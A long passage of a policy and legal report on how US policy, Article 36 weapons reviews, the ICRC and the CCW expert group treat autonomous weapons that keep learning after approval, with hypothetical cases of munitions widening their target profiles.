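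The argument is therefore a good reason to update the weapon often between missions, with tests on recent footage. It is a much weaker reason to let the weapon learn in flight, which would help only if the enemy's changes mattered within hours and the weapon could learn correctly from them without labels.

### What the United States requires after a change

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban learning after deployment or mention it by name, but its rules on changes still apply.

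Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change to the system must be tested to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Engineers are to use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order further tests of each new or revised state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

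The directive's provision about states suits hand-written software better than learned models. A drone might have three states: searching, tracking and attacking. An update could make it mistake tractors for tanks without changing those states or the rules for moving between them. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the directive does not define "critical safety features", so a developer and a tester could disagree about whether the false-alarm rate on tractors is one.

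A weapon also needs new approval from senior officials, both before formal development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Many small updates could together make a substantial difference even if no single update does, and the directive gives no rule for adding them up. Some weapons never need this approval, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, as long as they target only objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

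DoD Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify a failure rate or a number of trials. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries, and the acceptable risk depends on the mission. A single number is unlikely to suit both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a village, but without one the public can't tell whether the Pentagon would require 30 trials after an update or 3,000.

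The directive does address the danger of an outdated weapon. It requires the armed services to watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more tests, and testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Of the five cases, this policy is written for updates between missions. A duty to test "any further changes" would be very hard to meet for a weapon that changed its own weights in flight, unless officials counted the learning procedure as the approved system and its results as normal operation, which the wording also allows.

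The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version still seems to be the latest public one.

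The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. But it also orders standard methods for testing national-security AI and aims to prevent companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would rule out an undisclosed update from a supplier, though not necessarily a change that a weapon makes to itself. The memorandum also calls for robustness, defined as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions, which no sample of trials drawn from the intended conditions can demonstrate.

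Definitions may change too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the update should tighten them. The definitions affect testing because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Congress may also add requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

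France has come closer to a rule about learning itself. In 2021 its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that the country give up weapons programmed to change their own operating rules, especially on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. This advice, which is not a testing standard, distinguishes changes by who makes them rather than by their size, as the American directive does. Under the French approach, engineers could replace a drone's recogniser every week, but a drone that changed its own criteria for identifying targets in flight would probably be unacceptable, even if the change was small and correct.

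## Legal analysis of weapons that change after approval

A weapon can pass every engineering test and still be unlawful to use, so lawyers are supposed to examine it too. The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

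### What Article 36 requires

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol and are bound by this rule, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined but still review their weapons. The US government does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires it. Buchan thinks every state has at least a narrower duty, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for IHL, and they can hardly do that if they field weapons that nobody has checked against it.

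The review can be light while a weapon is only an idea, but it should become more thorough during development. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and they can approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist of those limits.

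The legal review of an artillery shell can be fairly short. US military lawyers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned category. They leave the choice of target to the soldiers who fire it. An autonomous weapon's software takes over part of that choice, so reviewers must also consider whether its users could still comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) concludes that the traditional method is insufficient for such weapons.

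Even an expanded review assumes that the weapon at the front behaves like the one the lawyers examined. If Buchan's vehicle kept learning, the checklist would describe only how it behaved on the day of the tests. A month later the vehicle might also make mistakes at low speed, and a commander who followed the checklist exactly would get no warning.

### When a change makes a weapon new

The Protocol does not define "new". States that conduct reviews generally include some modified weapons, but they differ on which modifications require a review. Britain said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to a further review. The Australian Department of Defence requires one before a "materially modified" weapon enters service, and its 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again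 if a modification alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change and rejects the idea that AI weapons need continuous review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be a material change, but modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into the attackers' networks would be.

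It can be hard to tell whether retraining a target recogniser changes a weapon enough to require a new legal review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss an example from a 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the recogniser no longer identifies them as military objectives, and developers have to update it, perhaps within hours. Under Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion becomes invalid and a single office at headquarters must review the weapon again. An update meant to restore the weapon's original use could still require a review, because the weapon's effects would change if the new recogniser also mistook a farm trailer stacked with tyres for a tank.

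US policy has left this question open for years. Before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons directive in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* asked it to define how senior officials should handle retrained models. McKee and Colclough still say the Army should consider when retraining requires a new legal review.

They propose letting lawyers in field units conduct preliminary reviews, letting regional commands review changes to a system that headquarters has already approved, and using AI to help decide which cases are urgent. The concern about speed is common enough that Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical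 knowledge to review AI. Even with a description of an update's intended effects, a brigade's lawyer needs test results to know how it changed the system.

The alternative is continuing review. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* divides it into three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the state's legal obligations are, then determine whether the finished weapon is lawful, and finally monitor whether it remains lawful in use. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) also includes oversight throughout a system's life among its remedies. Continuing review works well when people release each new version, because the lawyers know when to review the weapon again.

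### Reviewing a weapon that learns on the battlefield

A weapon that updates itself in use gives them no such signal. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, is about these weapons.

The paper begins with the simplest option, a single review before deployment. Reviewers would have to anticipate everything the weapon might encounter, how each experience might change its behaviour, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. This is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained weapons, because combat is unpredictable and enemies deliberately act in unexpected ways.

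Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews in the field. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If a munition learns something on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, it may already have been used in combat for four days with behaviour that nobody had reviewed.

The paper argues that each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. The series of reviews as a whole satisfies Article 36 if reviewers are sufficiently certain that the weapon will not go beyond those behaviours. Otherwise, they must shorten the interval between reviews or have engineers restrict the learning. This argument holds even though the weapon modifies itself, because the duty to review a modified weapon can apply whether a person or the software made the change.

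To illustrate this condition, suppose engineers let the toy recogniser shift at most 0.05 of weight a week from the outline to the engine, with the threshold still at 0.6. The table shows the worst case for the same tractor as before, which scores 0.9 on the engine and 0.4 on the outline.

| Weeks since the review | Largest possible engine weight | Tractor's total | Reported as an armoured vehicle? |
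|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.550 | No |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.575 | No |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.600 | No, but exactly at the threshold |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.625 | Yes |

For this tractor, a review could cover two weeks of learning but not three. Real models are too large for this calculation, and a limit on how much each weight may change is little help in predicting which objects the model will start to misidentify.

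The paper bases its threshold for another legal review on the difference between optimising a behaviour and modifying it, and gives no numerical scale of legal risk. A weapon optimises when it gets better at pursuing a fixed goal without increasing the risk of unlawful behaviour, for example by learning to aim ahead of a moving target. This does not strictly require another review, although one might be prudent. A weapon modifies its behaviour when it learns something that increases the danger to civilians or creates a new kind of danger, and it then needs another review. Designers could keep a weapon below the threshold by preventing it from learning, for example, to attack closer to civilians than the first review had assumed, even if attacking closer would destroy more targets.

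### A better route and a wider target profile

A hypothetical munition approved for attacks on armoured vehicles might learn in use that flying low behind a line of trees hides it from the enemy for longer. Over empty fields, this would probably count as optimisation, because the munition would still attack the same kind of target. But the new route might cross a village, where the munition could fall on a house if the enemy shot it down. Flying low might also leave an operator two seconds to abort the attack instead of ten. Either change would increase the risk to civilians and require a new review. Engineers could guard against both with fixed limits in ordinary code.

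Now suppose the munition often detects soldiers in pick-up trucks beside tanks and begins to attack pick-ups as well. Under the paper's test, this is a modification because it exposes a large group of civilian drivers to attack, even though the developer might say that the munition's goal is still to destroy enemy vehicles and that it now does so more effectively. The paper quotes William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, who considers it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but not to loosen constraints that reflect the law on targeting.

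Adding pick-ups is particularly dangerous because of the ICRC's distinction between kinds of military objective. A tank is a military objective by its nature, and will normally still be one when the munition arrives. A civilian truck becomes one only through its use, such as carrying soldiers to the front. The munition's new rule might correctly classify most pick-ups on a road in the morning, then misclassify them in the afternoon, when families are fleeing along it.

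The paper and the ICRC would require new reviews in slightly different cases:

| What the munition learns | New review if the test is greater or different risk to civilians | New review if the test is any change to target selection, engagement or effects |
|---|---|---|
| A better route over empty fields | No | Probably not |
| A better route over a village | Yes | Yes |
| To attack pick-ups as well as tanks | Yes | Yes |
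| To recognise and avoid ambulances more reliably | No | Yes |

The last row supports the ICRC's stricter test, because someone has to establish that the munition has become better at recognising ambulances and no worse at recognising anything else. The 2023 paper's threshold depends on the same information. To decide whether a learned change needs a review, people must know whether it increased the risk, and finding that out takes much of the work of a review. The paper mentions research on weapons that would report their own changes. Such a weapon could report that its weights had changed, but if it had begun to mistake tractors for tanks, it would not detect the error.

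If the munition learns a wider target profile during a flight, there is also no time for a new review. To meet the paper's conditions, reviewers would have to approve attacks on pick-ups before launch, or engineers would have to make sure that the munition could not add pick-ups to its target profile.

### The ICRC's argument about prediction

The ICRC thinks some learning weapons would be unlawful no matter how often lawyers reviewed them. Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users can't direct them at a specific military objective or can't limit their effects as the law requires. To direct an autonomous weapon, its user must know what will trigger a strike. If the user can't understand, predict or explain what the software will do, launching the weapon is, in the ICRC's words, "tantamount to blind firing". Learning adds to the problem when it changes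 the weapon during an attack, which the ICRC regards as beginning when the weapon is activated.

Someone who launches a Harpy already has to anticipate which radars might switch on in the area over about nine hours. If the munition adjusted its recogniser while it circled, the user would also have to anticipate how the recogniser would change. Those changes would depend on the signals it received, including any the enemy sent to mislead it, and by the eighth hour it might be applying a rule the user had never considered.

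The ICRC qualifies this argument, saying that learning after activation "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature. It uses the stronger word "likely" for machine-learning systems, such as complex swarms, whose effects a commander could not reasonably anticipate. A flight controller that learned to compensate for a bent wing would not fit this description, because the user could still predict what the munition would attack.

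A weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon launched against a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. To avoid this, the user needs to understand the weapon's sensors, target profile and likely errors, and how it reacts to deception. If the weapon learns during use, that knowledge can become out of date before the munition lands.

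The weapon's surroundings therefore matter a great deal. A learning munition far out at sea, with no merchant ships nearby, might have few civilian objects to attack by mistake, however much its target profile changed. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians.

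The ICRC cites a 1907 treaty that required certain sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. Engineers could follow this precedent by making a munition shut down if its recogniser changed too much, but they would need to measure how much the change affected what the munition would attack, not just how far the recogniser's weights had moved.

### The argument that existing law is enough

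Not everyone thinks that unpredictability calls for a ban. Ethik und Militär's *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that it affects how, when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but does not support blanket conclusions about them. Buchan's account of Article 36 shows how reviewers could apply this approach. They would expect technical experts to show that an AI weapon was explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts couldn't, the reviewers might allow the weapon only for defensive tasks, in stable surroundings or under constant human control. If those restrictions were not enough, they could reject the weapon under existing law.

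Learning might also spare civilians. A recogniser could learn what the local ambulances look like, for example, or that local farmers carry long pipes on their shoulders. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so if a learning munition made fewer mistakes than the alternatives, a commander might have a duty to prefer it. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* also points out that people and ordinary machines sometimes behave unexpectedly, and that armed forces accept some of this risk.

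It is less clear how well such a weapon would have to perform. The paper cites a proposal that it should do at least as well as a trained human operator, but the standard for humans is also unsettled. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty".

Learning might reduce a munition's mistakes, but this is a better argument for updating it between missions than for letting it learn in flight, because a commander needs evidence of the improvement before relying on the munition.

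Part of the disagreement is about the law itself and would remain even if the engineering were excellent. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe two ways to read IHL. Under the first, IHL regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines that does not produce unlawful results. Under the second, IHL also requires people to make certain evaluations and judgements. A munition that learned in flight and reliably made fewer mistakes could be lawful on the first reading but might still be unlawful on the second, because no person had evaluated the rule it used to choose its targets. They find no general answer in IHL to how much human involvement it requires.

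### Who could have foreseen the strike

Suppose the munition that learned to attack pick-ups kills a family fleeing in one. The commander who launched it had approved attacks on armoured vehicles. Whether the commander could have foreseen the strike depends on how many civilians used that road and on what the commander had been told about the munition's learning. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, in extracts annotated by Scharre (2023), requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and "transparent feedback on system status". A commander who saw a message that the recogniser had updated itself 14 times would at least know that something had changed, but not that pick-ups were now targets.

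The developer could more easily have foreseen this kind of mistake. Engineers who let a recogniser learn from whatever appears beside tanks should expect it to learn to recognise trucks, but they did not know which road the munition would fly over or who would be on it. The reviewing officials could have asked what the munition could learn and insisted on a fixed list of targets. It was their job to anticipate such problems, but they might have seen only test results from before the learning began.

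Each of them therefore knew part of what was needed to predict the strike. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac say it is still unclear whether responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with one person or several and, if several, how their contributions combine.

A criminal conviction usually requires more than a failure to foresee a consequence. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under the statute's general rule, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who honestly believed that the munition would attack only tanks does not meet that standard, and neither do the developer and the reviewers.

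Some courts have accepted less. In the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a commander who ignored a clear warning and launched the munition over a road full of refugees might be guilty. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about. But this rule fits badly here, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

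Intent is easier to prove after the first mistake. If the commander learns on Monday that the munitions are attacking pick-ups and launches more over the same road on Tuesday, the commander will find it hard to claim ignorance. If the weapons are frozen, Monday's strikes are good evidence of how they will behave on Tuesday. If they keep learning, the commander could claim to have believed that they had corrected the mistake, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove otherwise.

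Responsibility can be unclear even when a weapon does not learn. Just Security describes a swarm that a commander sends against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before it arrives, and the swarm searches for them one by one. If the swarm then breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. Learning during use would add a second uncertainty, because the swarm's criteria for identifying a tank might have changed as well as the tanks' positions.

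A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation for violations. The family's relatives would not need to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians, but they would have to show that the state broke a rule. The state might reply that nobody could have predicted what the munition would learn.

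Arguing that nobody could predict what the munition would attack could make the state's position worse, because the reviewers would then have had little basis for approving it and the commander little basis for launching it near civilians. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac conclude that using an autonomous weapon whose behaviour and effects people cannot sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. A state could therefore be responsible for an inadequate review or inadequate precautions even if nobody foresaw the particular mistake.

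Proving this would require evidence of what the munition had learned, which the strike would normally destroy. The SIPRI researchers also say that a weapon's use is lawful only if people can trace its operation and effects back to those responsible. A munition that learns in flight would probably have to transmit a record of each change before impact, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming the radio link.

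## The record of international discussions

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years, but they have written very little about weapons that learn. China treats learning beyond human expectations as one sign that a weapon is unacceptable. The United States accepts that military systems may learn, and wants the states that use such systems to check that they stay safe. The GGE's draft is closer to the American view, since it would let a weapon learn in use as long as it does not change the limits people set for its mission.

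### China's five traits

In April 2018 China gave the GGE a position paper that listed five basic characteristics of a LAWS. In a second paper, in 2022, it used nearly the same list to describe the autonomous weapons that it considers unacceptable and wants states to ban:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
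- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by interacting with its environment, and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

The last trait covers only weapons that learn in ways people did not expect. It would not include a flight controller that adjusts to a bent wing, because its designers intended that. A munition approved for use against tanks that learned to attack pick-up trucks would probably qualify, unless someone had foreseen it. China does not specify whose expectations count, and the developer, the legal reviewer and the commander may expect different things.

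It is also unclear whether the trait covers learning before deployment. Reinforcement learning researchers call any simulator an "environment", even AlphaGo Zero's simulated board. A literal reader could therefore apply the trait to a weapon that did all its learning in a laboratory and then operated with frozen weights. But China describes a device that learns, which fits a deployed weapon better.

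Whether a weapon must have all five traits matters even more, because a ban that required all of them would cover almost nothing. Armies want to be able to stop their weapons, and a weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal and has little military use. The munition that learned to attack pick-ups is lethal, autonomous and evolving, but its maker could avoid the ban by adding an abort command. Even without one, the ban probably would not cover the munition, because it still targets vehicles rather than houses.

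| How the traits combine | What the ban would cover |
|---|---|
| A weapon needs all five | Almost nothing that an army would want to build |
| Any one is enough | Every lethal weapon, including rifles |
| Lethality and autonomy, plus any one of the other three | The munition that learned to attack pick-ups, even with an abort command |

The last row makes the most sense as a rule, but nothing in China's wording establishes it. The list does include the phrase "but not limited to", which counts slightly against requiring all five traits. Each additional required trait would narrow the ban further.

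China answers the criticism that the list is too narrow by saying that it covers only the weapons to be banned. Under the 2022 paper, states would regulate the rest. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but they would have to comply with IHL and remain under human control, and people would have to be able to suspend them at any time. A narrow ban may also be easier for states to agree on.

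This reply is fair, but it leaves some weapons neither banned nor acceptable. Suppose that a munition learns in flight, shuts itself down after two hours, and loses its radio link to jamming. Because it shuts itself down, it does not count as impossible to terminate, so it would escape a ban that requires all five traits. But it is not an acceptable weapon either, because people cannot suspend it at any time. The narrow list also suits a country that is developing autonomous weapons itself. In 2018 Chinese delegates supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

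### Learning as something to monitor

The GGE did not adopt China's list. Its 2019 report included self-adaptation, the ability to redefine goals, predictability and reliability among the characteristics of these weapons that might need further clarification. This made learning a topic for discussion, but the report gave states no instructions about it.

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding document outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, endorsing states should make sure, for example through monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in military AI that learns by itself or updates continuously.

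The wording closely resembles the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and leaves the same doubt about which safety features count as critical.

The declaration covers all military AI, and monitoring is a reasonable rule for much of it. If software that schedules aircraft repairs learns to make a mistake, a mechanic can correct it the next day. Monitoring also suits updates made between missions. It is much less useful for a munition that learns in flight, because the first sign of a fault may be a strike on a civilian target, such as a tractor.

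### The clause on mission parameters

The GGE's own instruction came from the rolling text, which its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced in 2024. He wanted to move delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical detail, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of the text from November 2024 and March, May and September 2025.

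The text that the GGE on LAWS reached on 18 December 2025 refers directly to learning. It lists measures by which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One is to prevent the system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The agreement was provisional, since delegates had accepted that no part was final until the whole text was agreed.

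The clause would permit in-use learning that left the mission parameters unchanged. A munition could, for example, retrain its recogniser throughout a flight. The word "including" makes machine learning only one example, so the clause would also cover hand-written code that let a drone extend its own search area.

The draft's definition of a LAWS does not mention learning, so China's fifth trait is not a criterion. The definition puts a Harpy with a fixed list of radar frequencies in the same category as a munition that rewrites its own code. The GGE thus treated learning as a matter of control, not as grounds for a separate category of weapon.

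The clause is most useful for protecting limits that ordinary code can enforce. The same list of measures includes confining a weapon to a defined perimeter and giving it a means of deactivation or self-destruction. A perimeter would do little to restrict the weapon if the learning software could move it. A developer could comply by storing the boundary where that software cannot change it, and an inspector could check this without understanding the recogniser's weights.

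The clause is much weaker on target types, and how much weaker depends on how users specify the target. A Harpy's user specifies radar frequency bands, so a munition that added a band would clearly be changing a parameter. The user of a drone with a learned recogniser specifies only "armoured vehicles", and retraining can add tractors, as in the toy example, without changing those words. The December draft does not define mission parameters, so one could argue either that the parameter is the wording, which has not changed, or that it is the set of objects the drone will attack, which has. The clause therefore gives the firmest protection for weapons with simple written target lists, and these weapons are the least likely to learn.

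Other parts of the draft might cover the tractor. The draft would require users to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects in an attack, as IHL does, and it presents using a weapon that fails this test as prohibited. The clause on mission parameters begins with the weaker words "States should".

### From "significantly" to "material"

The chair discussed the December draft online on 28 January 2026 with observers (states outside the CCW, international organisations and civil society groups). *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that concerns at the meeting included the word "significantly" and the wording on machine learning.

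The word "significantly" would understandably worry them. Suppose a munition may search a square 10 kilometres on each side. If it moves one edge outward by 100 metres, it adds only 1% to the area, but the new strip might contain a school. It could also make ten such changes in one flight, and the draft has no rule for adding them up. The Pentagon's directive has the same problem with many small updates.

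The term "real-time" is also awkward, because an automatic process that retrains a fleet's recogniser overnight would not normally count as real-time learning. The clause could still cover such a process because of the word "including", but a state that wanted to exclude overnight updates could cite "real-time" to support its argument.

The GGE negotiated the final wording in its last week, from 31 August to 4 September. In a United Nations transcript, one delegate called the paragraphs on human control "the heart of our discussion" and recalled that governments had created the group as a preventive measure, before the weapons were in use. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft in which the clause was apparently paragraph 37(d). According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, the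 chair said that the changes to 37(d) were mainly stylistic and that the draft now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

The new word, "material", may matter more than the chair suggested, because "significantly" could refer to the size of the change alone. Lawyers usually call a change material if it would affect a decision. An extra 100 metres of empty field would not be material, but it would be if there were a school in it, because a commander who knew about the school might not have launched the munition. Someone must still judge which changes are material, however, and a munition in flight cannot be relied on to make that judgement about itself.

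### Turkey's interpretation

On the evening of 4 September, Turkey asked the chair to record its understanding of the clause, by then numbered 36(d). According to a United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said the paragraph does not rule out "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and gave self-protection and navigation as examples.

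Navigation is an easy example because a drone that finds a new way around a hill is still attacking the same kind of target in the same area. Self-protection could involve force, for instance if an armed uncrewed vehicle fired at whatever was shooting at it. Under Turkey's interpretation, firing back would be acceptable if a person had authorised it beforehand, even though nobody had chosen the particular target.

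The interpretation is consistent with the December wording, but it makes the clause's effect depend heavily on the original authorisation. If a commander authorises attacks on "armoured vehicles", a munition that learns to attack pick-ups has arguably changed its parameters, but it would stay within them if the commander had authorised attacks on "enemy vehicles". A state could therefore comply with the clause, yet weaken its restriction on the weapon, by authorising more at the start. The draft's separate measure on limiting the types of targets should prevent the broadest authorisations, though it does not specify how narrow they must be.

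Turkey also said that references to human judgement and control do not create new legal standards or require constant direct control, and that the report should not oblige states to share source code or training data. This last point would make the clause hard for outsiders to verify. An inspector would need to see the code to confirm that a munition's software cannot move its search boundary, and would probably also need the training data to understand what the recogniser might learn.

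Turkey has a practical interest in the matter because the Kargu-2's maker is Turkish. Turkey's statement does not bind other states, and it came before the group had finished the report. The chair asked whether anyone else wanted to speak on the issue, and nobody did. Their silence is weak evidence of agreement, because the delegates had to finish the report that night and the meeting ended immediately afterwards.

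The chair proposed "stopping the clock" so that the meeting could continue. The official date of adoption is 4 September, although according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch calls the final report "significantly watered down".

### Which kinds of learning the clause covers

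The table below shows how the clause applies to the five cases if the changes to it were as minor as the chair described. It uses the December wording with "materially" in place of "significantly".

| Case | Does the clause apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collected data, then frozen | No | The learning ended before anyone set mission parameters |
| 2. Self-generated experience, then frozen | No | The same, however unusual the training was |
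| 3. Updated between missions | Not if people release the update; uncertain if the process is automatic | A person who releases an update has intervened |
| 4. Updated during a mission | Yes, if the update materially changes a mission parameter | It is uncertain whether a shift in what the recogniser accepts counts as such a change |
| 5. Redesigns its own code or training procedure | Not in the laboratory; in a deployed weapon, on the same condition as case 4 | "Including" makes the clause broad enough to cover rewritten code |

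An officer could install an update on a thousand drones without anyone having examined it, and this would still literally count as human intervention. The measure would be much stronger if it required the person intervening to know how the update had changed the weapon's choice of targets.

Automatic updates between missions also make it unclear what counts as "the system". Suppose a server automatically collects footage from returning drones, retrains the recogniser and loads the new weights overnight. If the server is part of the weapon system, the system has modified itself. Otherwise, the modification came from outside, and the clause may not apply even though no person made the change.

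Earlier drafts of the GGE's definition described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. The final report defines it as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the older phrase suggested a component counted as part of the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. On that reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it.

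A drone can likewise fly without the server that retrained it the night before, so the older definition would probably have excluded the server. The new one leaves more room to include it. The chair maintained that the two phrases have the same meaning, but a post on EJIL: Talk! questions this and suggests that looser networks of sensors and software could now fall within the definition. They might then also fall under the duty to review new weapons. Extending that duty to retraining servers would be useful, though there is no sign that the delegates had them in mind.

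Another part of the December draft covers most updates made between missions. Under it, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. This does not depend on mission parameters or on who made the change. It would apply if the retrained recogniser began to report the tractor, provided that someone tested the recogniser and noticed. The review would come too late for a change made during a flight.

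### Training before deployment

Neither of these clauses would restrict how developers train a weapon in the laboratory, but other parts of the December draft apply at that stage. States should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and take steps to reduce bias, including in data sets. The weapon's designers and developers must also take the draft's prohibitions and measures into account. These provisions don't distinguish between a model trained on collected pictures and one that practised against itself. That is sensible if neither model keeps learning after training, though "bias in data sets" is a poor description of a fault in a reward formula or a simulator.

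The draft had also said that states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring a LAWS that could not be used in compliance with IHL. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought that "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraph would have given states a duty before anyone used the weapon, for example when a company sold a munition whose learning nobody could predict, though it would not have banned any training method.

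Two smaller disputes would affect how a learning weapon is tested. Some delegations wanted the text to require that a weapon be "predictable" and "explainable". In a United Nations transcript, one delegate replied that these terms have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The same delegate wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations". Without that word, AlphaDogfight's simulator, which gave every agent perfect information about its opponent, would satisfy a duty to run simulations.

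The chair also weakened the requirement that people understand a weapon. Under the December draft, states should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. On 3 September the chair argued that understanding is difficult to ensure, and changed the text so that it need only be possible to understand them. The difference may be small for a weapon that no longer learns, because people can be trained to understand it. A munition that learns in flight might pass the weaker test if an engineer could work out its behaviour afterwards from a log, but that would not help the commander who has to launch it.

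### What the report asked of governments

France reminded the other delegations that the report is not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. The legal force of each paragraph was still sensitive. The US delegate wanted the report to state every existing legal principle accurately and clearly distinguish everything else from those principles. Turkey listed paragraphs that use "must" and accepted them only as descriptions of existing obligations. Paragraph 36 is not on that list, which suggests that its clause on mission parameters remained a recommendation, although the list was not exhaustive.

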